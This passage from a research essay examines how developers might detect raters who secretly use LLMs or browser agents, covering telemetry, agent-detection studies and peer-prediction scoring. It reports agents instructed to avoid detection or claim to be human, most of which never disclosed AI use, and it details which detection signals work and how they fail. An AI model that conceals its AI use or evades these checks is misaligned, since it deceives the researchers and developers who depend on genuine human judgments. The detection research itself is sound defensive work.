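There is some evidence that telemetry can predict how well people do clicked tasks. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur logged clicks, scrolling, mouse movement, key presses and focus changes on Mechanical Turk, then trained models to predict the quality of the work from those logs. They called this method task fingerprinting.

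In the simplest task, workers had to tick the nouns in a list of 40 words. Of 185 submissions, 116 passed a threshold of 80% correct. A decision tree, which sorts cases using a short series of yes-or-no tests, was 83.2% accurate at predicting which submissions passed, compared with 62.7% for predicting that all of them would.

The task's design explains part of that success. An average list had 11 nouns and 29 other words, so a worker who ticked nothing would have 72.5% correct, and three correct ticks would reach 80%. On such a list, anyone who ticked fewer than three boxes would fail, and the model's inputs included the number of boxes ticked. Rzeszotarski and Kittur recognised this problem and removed the click features. Using only scrolling, mouse movement and a measure of delay, the model was still 78.3% accurate, well above the baseline.

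The 185 submissions came from only 21 people, and the published description does not say whether the same people appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, the model could do well partly by recognising their habits. Adding each worker's identity as an input raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89, so individual workers' results were evidently very consistent.

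A rater's job is closer to the reading task, in which workers read a passage and answered eight multiple-choice questions and one short written question. The correlation for this task was only 0.26, so the logs accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Many of the successful workers had pasted their short answer from the passage, so a developer who treated pasting as a sign of bad work would have marked down some of the best submissions.

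Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, tested the idea on a task closer to preference labelling. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged how relevant a web page was to a search topic, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". The dataset covers 106 workers and 3,984 completed tasks, and includes logs of focus changes, pasting, clicks, scrolls and mouse movements. Experts had already judged the same pages, so the researchers could reduce both scales to relevant or not relevant and check the workers' answers against the experts'.

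About 65.6% of the judgments were correct, so a model that always predicted "correct" would be right that often. The best model using only behaviour was 68.8% accurate on workers who were not in its training data, an improvement of 3.2 percentage points. It used the order of events, such as a click followed by a scroll. A simpler decision tree, comparable to the one Rzeszotarski and Kittur used, was only 60.4% accurate, which is worse than always predicting "correct".

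The predictions were more useful for combining several people's judgments. When Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to judgments predicted to be more reliable, and dropped those predicted to be least reliable, the combined answers were correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. Other information about workers has not always helped. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) used questionnaire answers and reasoning test scores to weight crowdworkers' judgments of whether statements were true, and found no noticeable improvement in agreement with the reference judgments.

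Both telemetry studies predict quality, and neither could have measured LLM use because they took place before ChatGPT existed. A rater with a good LLM may give more correct answers than one without, so a model trained to find mistakes would be unlikely to flag that rater and might learn to score them as reliable.

Even training a quality model is harder with preference labels. Goyal and colleagues needed expert answers to identify which judgments were right, but preference labelling typically has no true answer, because people may legitimately prefer different responses (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, models a careless rater as choosing by coin flip. That describes a bored rater reasonably well, but a rater who copies an LLM's verdicts makes consistent choices that are not their own.

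### When the chatbot is allowed

The experiment in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the behaviour at issue because it recorded people doing a clicked task with an LLM. The researchers gave 77 people a chatbot set up to make plausible mistakes, and measured overreliance mainly by how far those mistakes affected participants' answers.

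In one task, participants used checkboxes to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The task page filled the left half of the screen, and the chatbot and a search engine were on the right. A browser extension logged actions on the task page and the chatbot's page.

The researchers cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. One group came from seven people who relied heavily on the chatbot. They scrolled once on the chatbot's page, moved to the task page, clicked one ranking and went back for the next, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Another group came from 17 people who relied on the chatbot less. They read its answer, then returned to the task and made several rankings without going back.

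An annotation page cannot record scrolling in a chatbot, but it could record the other half of this pattern, a series of short absences each followed by one click. A rater who copies a chatbot's scores on 12 criteria may go back and forth for each one. A single choice between A and B needs only one trip, so there is no repetition to detect. A rater could also avoid these repeated absences by keeping both windows in view and reading the chatbot's scores without clicking on its page.

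In the article-summary and trip-planning tasks, some participants began by scrolling through the task page with occasional pauses, which the researchers interpreted as careful reading. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. That somewhat supports using early reading time as a signal, although a person can read carefully and still ask a chatbot afterwards.

In the ranking task, some heavy chatbot users paused for a long time before asking the chatbot, then accepted its answer. That pause would look much like thoughtful reading to anyone who could see only the annotation page.

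These patterns are preliminary. The analysis produced 154 groups of segments. The researchers kept 54 as reliable and found clearly high or low overreliance in 18. Some patterns are based on only a handful of people. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits so that they would need it. The study therefore compares people who relied heavily on an LLM with people who relied on it less, and it can't show how either group differs from raters who used none.

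Liu, Zhou and colleagues had each participant do one survival ranking with the chatbot and one without it, and used the difference in scores to measure overreliance. If the dataset they released includes logs from the unaided rankings, other researchers could test how well activity on the task page alone distinguishes aided from unaided rankings. The test would cover only people who were not hiding their chatbot use, but it would take very little work.

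### What is known about AI-training contractors

Some paid raters probably do use LLMs secretly. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models, whose projects include reviewing ChatGPT's responses. Two of the three said that people had been dismissed for using AI. One said this happened all the time and that many people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

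Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI writing, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. Their instructions call AI-detection tools unreliable and tell reviewers not to use them, but to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. Reviewers must also not tell the people they review what made them suspicious, because that could help those people hide their AI use.

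Reviewers can check wording and punctuation only when a contractor has written something. If a contractor submits a label without a rationale, speed is the only one of these signs left. The dismissals are therefore evidence that contractors use AI and that reviewers catch some of them, probably through their writing. They can't be used to estimate how many raters click the rating an LLM chose, because those raters are the least likely to be caught. The accusations also have no independent check. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI, and that the answer is usually yes.

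Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Telemetry might well show that this person was not reading the responses. A developer who concluded that the contractor was using an LLM would be wrong about the cause, and the labels would need a different remedy from LLM-generated ones.

Companies that manage such work already collect a lot of data about how people do it. Two of the contractors in Cox's article worked for Mercor, which said it forbids LLM use, invests heavily in detection tools and removes experts it has confirmed used LLMs. The statement does not describe the tools or their error rates. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, follows a woman who had to install monitoring software for Mercor before her first project. Her next job was rating a chatbot's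 conversations with users on criteria including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

The most detailed description of such monitoring comes from a legal dispute over Outlier, a Scale AI platform where freelancers produce training data. The European privacy group noyb filed complaints about the platform in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and workers agree to them, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*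 (2026). Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

If the description is accurate, Scale AI has far richer logs than any of the academic studies. But the company can't use them to test whether the signals detect LLM use unless it knows which workers used an LLM.

Outside researchers have much less data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses, the label and often a timestamp. They don't reliably include raters' identities, and they usually omit time on task. If a dataset has both identities and timestamps, the gap between a rater's consecutive labels is the longest time the rater can have spent on the second one. That could reveal that someone labels 1,000-word items every ten seconds, but not why they are so quick.

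No published study appears to have logged people as they labeled preferences, established which of them used an LLM, and measured how well the logs identified those who did. The uncertainty is, if anything, greater for expert graders. They write longer rationales and have more reasons to consult outside sources, so error rates from five-minute surveys may not apply to them. A developer that publishes an evaluation by expert graders could at least state its rules on AI use, how it enforced them, and how many graders it removed.

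### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could test whether the signals carry over to clicked ratings by randomly assigning raters to work unaided, with a search engine or with an LLM, then checking how well the telemetry predicts each rater's assignment. One existing tool, Crowd_Frame, already logs nearly all the necessary events and would only need to add visibility changes and the length of each copied text.

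A reasonable study would have about 900 raters, 300 in each group. If a rule flagged none of the 300 people using search, the researchers could be fairly confident that its false-positive rate for such raters was below 1%. If it caught 60% of the LLM users, the margin of error would be five or six percentage points. Raters should work at home on their own computers and complete enough comparisons for habits such as keeping a dictionary open to appear in the log.

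The comparisons should vary in length, and some should depend on a fact that raters can check. The rationale box should be required on some items, optional on others and absent from the rest, in random order. This would separate the box's contribution to detection from that of the other signals. Otherwise, a detector might do well overall only because it was good at recognising pasted rationales.

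The search group is the essential part of the design. A rule might flag 60% of LLM users, 40% of raters who use search and 2% of unaided raters. Without a search group, the experiment would only compare LLM users with unaided raters, and the rule would look excellent, with a likelihood ratio of 30. The ratio for LLM users against raters who search is only 1.5. The search engine this group uses should not show AI summaries.

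The LLM group needs a reason to behave like people who are breaking a rule. Xu and Malkin's student volunteers, who had permission, pasted in long passages without shortening them. Telling people to cheat may not work either. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked workers to pretend to be clever cheaters, many submitted acceptable work. One solution would be to tell half of the LLM group to use a chatbot in the browser, let the other half use any device, and pay a bonus to everyone the detector fails to flag. The difference in recall between the halves would indicate how much of the signal disappears when raters try to hide their LLM use.

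Some participants will ignore their instructions. If members of the unaided group secretly use a chatbot and the detector flags them, the analysis will count those correct flags as false positives. With participants' consent, the researchers could record screens, as Appen did, and ask at the end whether participants used their phones to cheat, with no penalty for admitting it. They could then report the results twice, once by assigned group and once by what participants appear to have done. Recording might discourage cheating, so it would be sensible to record only a random part of each group.

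Researchers should choose the features and cutoffs on one set of raters and test them on another. If they split the data by task instead, the same rater could appear in both sets and the model could learn that person's habits. Goyal and colleagues tried both kinds of split, but only the split by rater tests how well the model would work on a new recruit.

Because the experiment would fix the share of raters using an LLM at one third, the researchers should report recall and the false-positive rate rather than precision, ideally separately for each combination of group and rationale condition. A rule that works when a rationale is required but fails when raters only click could still be worth using, but only on tasks that have a rationale box.

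## AI agents and assistants that act inside the page

In all the cases so far, a person still clicked the rating, even if a chatbot chose it. In full LLM delegation, a browser agent does both. The rater tells it to complete the comparisons, and it reads each prompt and both responses, picks one, clicks the button and moves on to the next item. The rater doesn't have to copy the item or open a chatbot in another window. The page might lose focus only once, when the rater types the instruction into the browser's side panel, and the agent could then work for hours. This is a prediction from how browsers handle focus, because researchers testing agents have mostly reported pastes, key presses and mouse movements rather than focus changes.

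### Completions, refusals and admissions

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents, from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on three versions of their drone survey. One prompt only told the agent to fill out the survey, another added an opinion about new technology, and the third asked it to answer naturally and avoid detection. They ran each combination ten times, for 270 runs. The table shows how many runs completed the survey.

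| Survey version | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asks participants not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Blocks copying and pasting | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini refused because the consent form called for authentic human responses. When Claude refused the basic survey, its stated reason was that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. Agents completed fewer runs of the basic survey when the prompt asked them to avoid detection. Claude completed three of ten runs with that prompt and Perplexity completed two, compared with nine each when the prompt included an opinion.

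Agents might refuse rating work less often, because an annotation page has no research consent form and a comparison of two responses looks less like a request for a personal opinion. Refusals also depend on the setup. In a test that Prolific published the same month, Gordon had Gemini complete a survey 25 times through Project Mariner, Google's browsing agent.

Surprisingly, the agents that finished usually reported using AI. Perplexity did so in 27 of its 28 completed surveys and Claude in 34 of 35, although each once named ChatGPT as the AI. By contrast, many of the people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using an LLM had denied it.

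This honesty seems to depend on the instructions. In January and February 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran nine agents 40 times each and told them to identify as human (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Six agents never disclosed AI use. The only one that disclosed it regularly used Gemini 2.5 Flash and did so in 40% of its runs.

### When the missing event is the evidence

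Agents enter text in different ways, and studies that tested the same agents largely agree on how each one does it. The third column of results comes from *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), which compared seven agents with 56 students on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum.

| Agent | Xu and Malkin | Rilla and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
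| Perplexity's Comet | Paste events | Tried to paste in every run | Pastes |
| ChatGPT Agent | Not tested | Tried to paste in every run | Pastes |
| Claude | No paste or key events | Not tested | Usually no paste or key events |
| Browser Use | Not tested | Never tried to paste | Key presses |
| Manus | Not tested | Never tried to paste | Key presses |

A paste rule would catch the first two agents if they wrote rationales. Claude's text appeared in the box without triggering any paste events or key presses. A person who types or pastes an answer normally triggers one or the other, so text that appears with neither is a sign that an agent entered it.

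Missing keystrokes count as evidence only if the logger was working. Some of Xu and Malkin's human participants also had no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the survey's script, but their sessions were missing every other event too. Claude's sessions still contained events such as mouse movements. Missing keystrokes can also have innocent explanations, such as dictation software or a browser that fills in a saved address.

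Mouse movement could expose an agent even when the rater only has to click a preference label, which leaves no typing or pasting to check. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent clicked, the page recorded a single mouse movement, at the exact spot of the click, followed by the press and release of the button. The students' pointers left a continuous trail as they moved across the page.

Some honest raters would also click without any recorded pointer movement. A touchscreen has no pointer to move, and people who cannot use a mouse may choose options by keyboard or voice. Touch events or key presses in the log might show that a rater used a touchscreen or keyboard, but a developer should check for assistive technology before accusing anyone.

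Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found the same kind of gap in 1,025 sessions of Claude controlling Chrome. Three of the four detectors they trained to sort visitors into humans and bots each classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. When they added "agent" as a third category, their detectors missed none of the agent sessions. They attribute the missing pointer trail to the automation software that carries out the clicks, not to how an LLM makes decisions, so an update to that software could remove this signal.

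Their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and did other tasks, so some of the separation may come from the difference in tasks. Wang and colleagues gave humans and agents the same tasks, which makes their comparison more convincing.

### From one page to another

A detector that works on one page may do much worse on another. Wang and colleagues built a model from behaviour alone that had an F1 score above 0.99 on tasks it had seen in training, but between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task it had not seen. The score also counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so it doesn't measure how many humans the model would wrongly flag on a new page. A developer would have to collect human and agent sessions on its own annotation page before relying on such a model.

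Adding technical details about the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, raised the scores on unseen tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined page events with network data that a server can record but a script in the page can't, such as how the browser sets up an encrypted connection. Its classifier identified six agents, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy on the paper's test site. Key presses and mouse movements helped to tell the Claude agent from the Gemini agent, so not every agent built on Claude lacks key presses.

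No single check caught all nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested. Paste logging caught two of them in every run and the other seven in none. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how likely a visitor is to be human, failed Browser Use and Manus every time but never Comet. Written answers separated the agents from human participants best. Three agents built entirely from free, open components came closest to human response times. Agents are therefore harder to detect when raters only click ratings, because those tasks provide timing but no written answers.

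Those three agents cost only electricity to run, once the user has a suitable computer. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 to complete a survey that paid people £0.75. Cost might deter some survey cheats, but probably not an expert rater whose time is worth much more.

These results all describe agents available before August 2026, and agents change quickly. The paper by Rilla and colleagues appeared at the end of September, but its agents ran in January and February. People can also configure agents to behave more like humans, so a check that catches every unmodified agent may miss some of the agents that matter most.

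### Prolific's bot check

Prolific launched its bot check in February 2026. Gordon tested it on 125 people with Prolific's highest approval ratings and on five agents that completed the survey 25 times each. Four used ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini, and Prolific built the fifth to avoid detection. The survey also included several other checks for comparison.

| Method | Agents caught | Humans passed | Accuracy |
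|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% | 95.0% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% | 94.2% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% | 85.2% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% | 59.7% |

Half of the completed surveys came from agents, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", did little better than guessing because they catch people who aren't reading, and agents read all of the text.

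The perfect score is impressive, but it comes from only five agents, and a sixth could change the result. If an agent leaves the same trace every time, its 25th run adds little to the first. Flagging none of the 125 humans is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%.

Mouse tracking may be more useful to a developer because anyone can build it. People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. But Gordon warns that the cutoffs probably need resetting for each survey, and false positives matter more when agents are rare. If agents did 1% of the work, and a check caught 94% of them but wrongly flagged 4% of humans, only 19% of the flagged work would come from agents.

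Sean Westwood, the Dartmouth political scientist, turned down an invitation to collaborate on the larger study that used this check. He objected that outsiders have no access to the tool, and he told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome.

In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), promises customers twice the cost of any response in which Prolific detects an agent. Bradley presents this as proof that the company trusts its system. The promise gives Prolific a reason to keep agents out, but it also means that Prolific pays only for the agents its own check flags. That doesn't make the test wrong, though it makes Westwood's objection about access more serious, since outside testing could settle the question.

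### How many agents are taking part

The larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026), covered 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. On Mechanical Turk, 11–16% of respondents appeared to be automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform. Retraction Watch counted Mechanical Turk, the outlier, as the thirteenth company.

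Even the flagged responses may not have come from LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots the researchers ran through the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades. This could mean that very few LLM agents took the survey, or that the check missed the competent ones. The pilot test makes the first explanation more likely, at least for agents like the five it included.

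*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives a much higher estimate. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for detecting AI agents, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The researchers had checked that the tests could separate verified humans from three AI agents. But failing a test does not prove that an agent answered, and people at home may fail more often than people sitting with a researcher.

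Agents' capabilities are less disputed than how often people use them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that read each survey page, kept to an assigned persona and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question included instructions for humans to type 17 and for LLMs to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

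Westwood's result makes it hard to defend any check that relies on sensible answers, including the gold labels that developers use to test raters. It does not contradict Prolific's result, because an agent can answer perfectly and still leave automated clicks in the log. Outsiders can't test Westwood's agent against Prolific's check, because Prolific has not opened its tool and Westwood withheld his code, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood*.

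They mainly object that completing a survey from a supplied link is much easier than remaining on a managed platform, where an agent would need a credible account, a long history and a verified identity. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The objection is a good one for surveys, but it is much less reassuring to a developer who employs raters. A rater who delegates work is a real person with a real account, and may have passed an interview and an identity check. They only have to switch on an agent after logging in. Platform defences against fake people don't address this, so the developer would depend on records of each session. Prolific's set-up guides for its bot check cover the survey and experiment tools Qualtrics, LimeSurvey and Pavlovia, so a developer with its own annotation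 page might have to build an equivalent.

A rater may also have an assistant read the page and recommend a response, then click the button themselves. The click would have a human pointer trail, so a check for automated clicks should not flag it. If the rater typed the question into a side panel, the log might contain a brief loss of focus while the page stayed visible, with no copied text. A rater who replied to a message in another window could leave the same record.

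## The case for testing the labels instead of the browser

A developer pays raters for their judgments, but a browser log checks for those only indirectly. The developer could instead test whether a rater's labels contain information that an LLM's labels would not. If they do, a person probably contributed something, regardless of which windows were open. Otherwise, the developer could have bought the same labels from an LLM, and how the rater produced them matters less.

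A test of the labels could catch raters whom telemetry misses, such as those who ask an LLM on a phone, and it wouldn't penalise honest raters for leaving the page to check facts. It needs no record of key presses or mouse movements, so a developer could run it on old labels, provided more than one person judged each item and the developer knows who made each label.

The hard part is measuring this extra information when nobody knows the right answers.

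### Why agreement favours the copier

Gold questions pick out careful people. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators on Prolific each completed nine preference tasks, two of which had known answers. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven. But the researchers used a reward model to construct the gold questions for half the annotators, and an LLM would probably get most of those right too.

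In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether each rater answers consistently. In their analysis, this often works better than comparing raters with experts. But it would not expose a rater who copies from an LLM, because the copied answers would usually be consistent too.

Comparing raters with one another can favor those who secretly use LLMs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a task in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, while an LLM agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. A majority is easier to match than one person, so the researchers also removed one person at a time and checked whether that person or the LLM agreed more with the rest. The LLM did at least as well in 84% of these comparisons. A developer who selected raters for their agreement with the others would therefore have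 preferred someone who copied this LLM to most of the honest raters.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods score raters by how their answers relate to other raters' answers, without knowing the correct ones. A simple one, correlated agreement, addresses a problem unrelated to LLMs. If 5% of messages are toxic, someone who marks every message "not toxic" without reading any will agree with a perfectly accurate rater 95% of the time.

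Correlated agreement removes this advantage by subtracting how often two raters' answers match on different items. The lazy rater's answer to one message also matches the accurate rater's answer to a different message 95% of the time, so the score is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. A rater can score above zero only if their answers vary from item to item along with other raters' answers.

Two raters who copy the same LLM agree on every item, and their answers vary from item to item, so this method scores both as excellent raters.

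### Comparing items on which the LLM gave the same answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt the method to deal with copiers. Their conditioned correlated agreement mechanism works as follows:

1. The developer has an LLM label the items. Its answer to an item is called Z.
2. The developer groups the items by Z and, within each group, counts how often each combination of answers occurs when two raters judge the same item. Two answers count as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would produce. With two options, this normally just means that the answers match. On a five-point scale, "A slightly better" might count as agreeing with "A clearly better".
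3. For each item a rater has labelled, the developer picks another rater who labelled it and adds a point if their answers agree.
4. The developer then picks a different item with the same Z that the second rater labelled, and subtracts a point if the first rater's original answer agrees with the second rater's answer to this other item.
5. The rater's score is the average of these results, weighted by how common each value of Z is.

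For each value of Z, the expected score is therefore

P(agree on the same item | Z) − P(agree on different items | Z).

The LLM labels are cheap, and some developers already have them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, LLMs labelled preferences using nearly the same guideline as the human annotators.

Take the items on which the LLM prefers response A, and suppose that two honest raters answer them as follows:

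| | Second rater says A | Second rater says B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater says A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| First rater says B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two raters agree on the same item with probability 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. Their answers on different items are unrelated, so those match with probability 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58. The honest score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. It is positive because the raters depart from the LLM on the same items more often than they would by chance.

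A rater who copies the LLM says A on all of these items. An honest peer says A on 70% of them, so the two agree 70% of the time whether the developer compares their answers on the same item or on different ones. The copier therefore scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

To compare this with the older methods, suppose also that the LLM prefers B on half of all items and that honest raters behave there as a mirror image. Each pair of raters would then score:

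| Pair of raters | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One copier, one honest rater | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without conditioning, two copiers score higher than two honest raters. Conditioning reduces a copier's score to zero, whoever the peer is. Honest raters also score lower when others copy, because comparing an honest rater with a copier gives zero. If half of an honest rater's peers copied, that rater's average score would fall from 0.22 to 0.11.

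### The honest rater who agrees with the LLM

Some people have the same taste as the LLM. An honest rater who answers A on every item where the LLM's answer is A will score zero, as a copier does, and no analysis of these labels alone can tell the two apart.

A rater who mostly agrees with the LLM may score higher, depending on which items they disagree on. Suppose this rater says B on only 10% of the items where the LLM prefers A, but always on items where the peer also says B. The score is 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14. If that 10% is unrelated to the peer's answers, the score is zero. So a person with unusual but sincere preferences can look like a copier without agreeing with the LLM especially often.

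Giving the same answers as an LLM is not generally good evidence of copying. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers that LLMs gave when Spiro asked them later, but they also moved towards what actually happened. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant evidence that LLMs had influenced the forecasts, though the study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Raters and LLMs could likewise agree because one response is better.

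A false zero does little harm if raters only apply the developer's own standards, but it does more if the labels work like votes or a poll, because predictable answers should still count. If the developer removed the lowest scorers, the remaining raters would disagree with the LLM more than the population does, and the developer would underestimate how many people share the LLM's view.

For the same reason, a low score is a poor basis for withholding pay. It shows that the developer gained little information from the labels, but the rater may still have done the work.

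### How well it detected simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment and an average of 73 questions per worker. The second has 10,461 comparisons of two LLM answers to the same prompt, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary labellers and two experts. Those labellers, whom the dataset's creators recruited on Prolific, averaged about 180 comparisons each.

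No record shows who cheated in either dataset, so the researchers treated the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. LLM cheaters gave an LLM's answer to every item. Random cheaters picked answers at random, in the same proportions as the dataset. Biased cheaters gave the most common answer 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters.

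The researchers compared their mechanism with plain agreement, ordinary correlated agreement and two other methods. One counts agreement between raters only when their shared answer differs from the LLM's. The other, expectation-maximisation, repeatedly uses estimates of the true answers to improve estimates of each rater's error rates, and vice versa.

The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5. The model named in each column is the one the LLM cheaters copied.

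| Method | Toxicity, GPT-4 | Preferences, GPT-4 | Preferences, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Agreement that differs from the LLM | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The mechanism helped most on preference labels copied from GPT-4, the strongest of the five LLMs tested. Its AUC was above 0.77 in nine out of ten of those simulations. In the worst tenth, the other methods had an AUC of 0.45 or less, so they ranked cheaters above honest raters more often than not. When the cheaters copied GPT-3.5, expectation-maximisation did better, probably because a weak LLM's answers look like a bad rater's. Today's LLMs are much stronger than all five, so even the GPT-4 results are dated, but they are more relevant than the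 GPT-3.5 results.

The developer doesn't need an LLM label for every item. With 15% of raters copying an LLM, labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the combinations tested.

An AUC of 0.85 is useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but it means the mechanism ranks about 15% of honest–cheater pairs in the wrong order. It also combines all three kinds of cheater, so it does not show how well the mechanism finds LLM cheaters. These LLM cheaters copied every answer, and a rater who copied only half, chosen at random, would score about halfway between them and an honest rater.

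### When copied labels still look human

In the worked example, the copier's LLM gave the same answers as the developer's, but in practice two runs of one LLM can differ. Suppose that on a quarter of the items the developer's run labeled A, another run is equally likely to answer A or B, and that on the rest it always answers A. Two copiers who each run the LLM again would agree on 87.5% of these items, but their answers to different items would match only 78% of the time. They would score about 0.09 without contributing any judgment, because the LLM's answers vary on the same items for both of them.

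Zhang and colleagues found this kind of leftover correlation throughout their data. They prove that honest work earns the most when this correlation is weaker than the correlation between two people, and it usually was. The one exception was GPT-4 on preference labels. After conditioning on a third run, two GPT-4 runs had a correlation measure of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two human raters. So the guarantee doesn't hold for the strongest LLM on the task that matters here. The mechanism probably still worked in the simulations because at most a fifth of the raters copied, so a copier's peers were mostly honest. If most people in a pool copied GPT-4, the copiers could outscore everyone else.

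The developer also has to guess which LLM the raters use. If it conditions the score on the wrong one, more of the copied signal remains in the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score separately for each likely LLM and keeping the lowest, since a copier should score low on at least one. This worked when cheaters chose between two LLMs and the developer had labels from both. But an honest rater whose judgments happen to resemble one LLM's labels would have more chances to get a low score.

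If every copier used a different LLM, Zhang and colleagues expect the older methods to expose them as outliers. Research on LLM errors makes that less certain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information nine LLMs from seven model families provide, using

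effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On one language task φ was 0.39, so the nine LLMs were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. On a preference task they were worth 2.0. The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three language tasks. Copiers who use different LLMs may therefore still resemble one another. That makes them harder to spot as outliers, but it also means that the developer's own LLM captures part of what they copied.

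A very capable LLM creates the opposite problem. If raters all miss a subtle error that the LLM catches, they will agree with one another and disagree with the LLM, so the mechanism will reward them for sharing a mistake.

### How many items it takes

The score is an average of noisy comparisons, so measuring it takes many items. In the worked example, with one peer and one comparison item each time, the gap between an honest rater and a copier is only about 1.6 standard errors after 20 items. It reaches about three standard errors after 73 items and nearly five after 180. Real raters differ from one another more than the two in the example, which is probably one reason the AUC was only 0.85 for raters who averaged 180 comparisons.

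At least two people also have to judge each item, which raises the cost for a developer that normally collects one label per comparison. Duplicating a random part of each rater's work would be cheaper, but the raters must not be able to tell which part.

### People who look at the LLM's answer first

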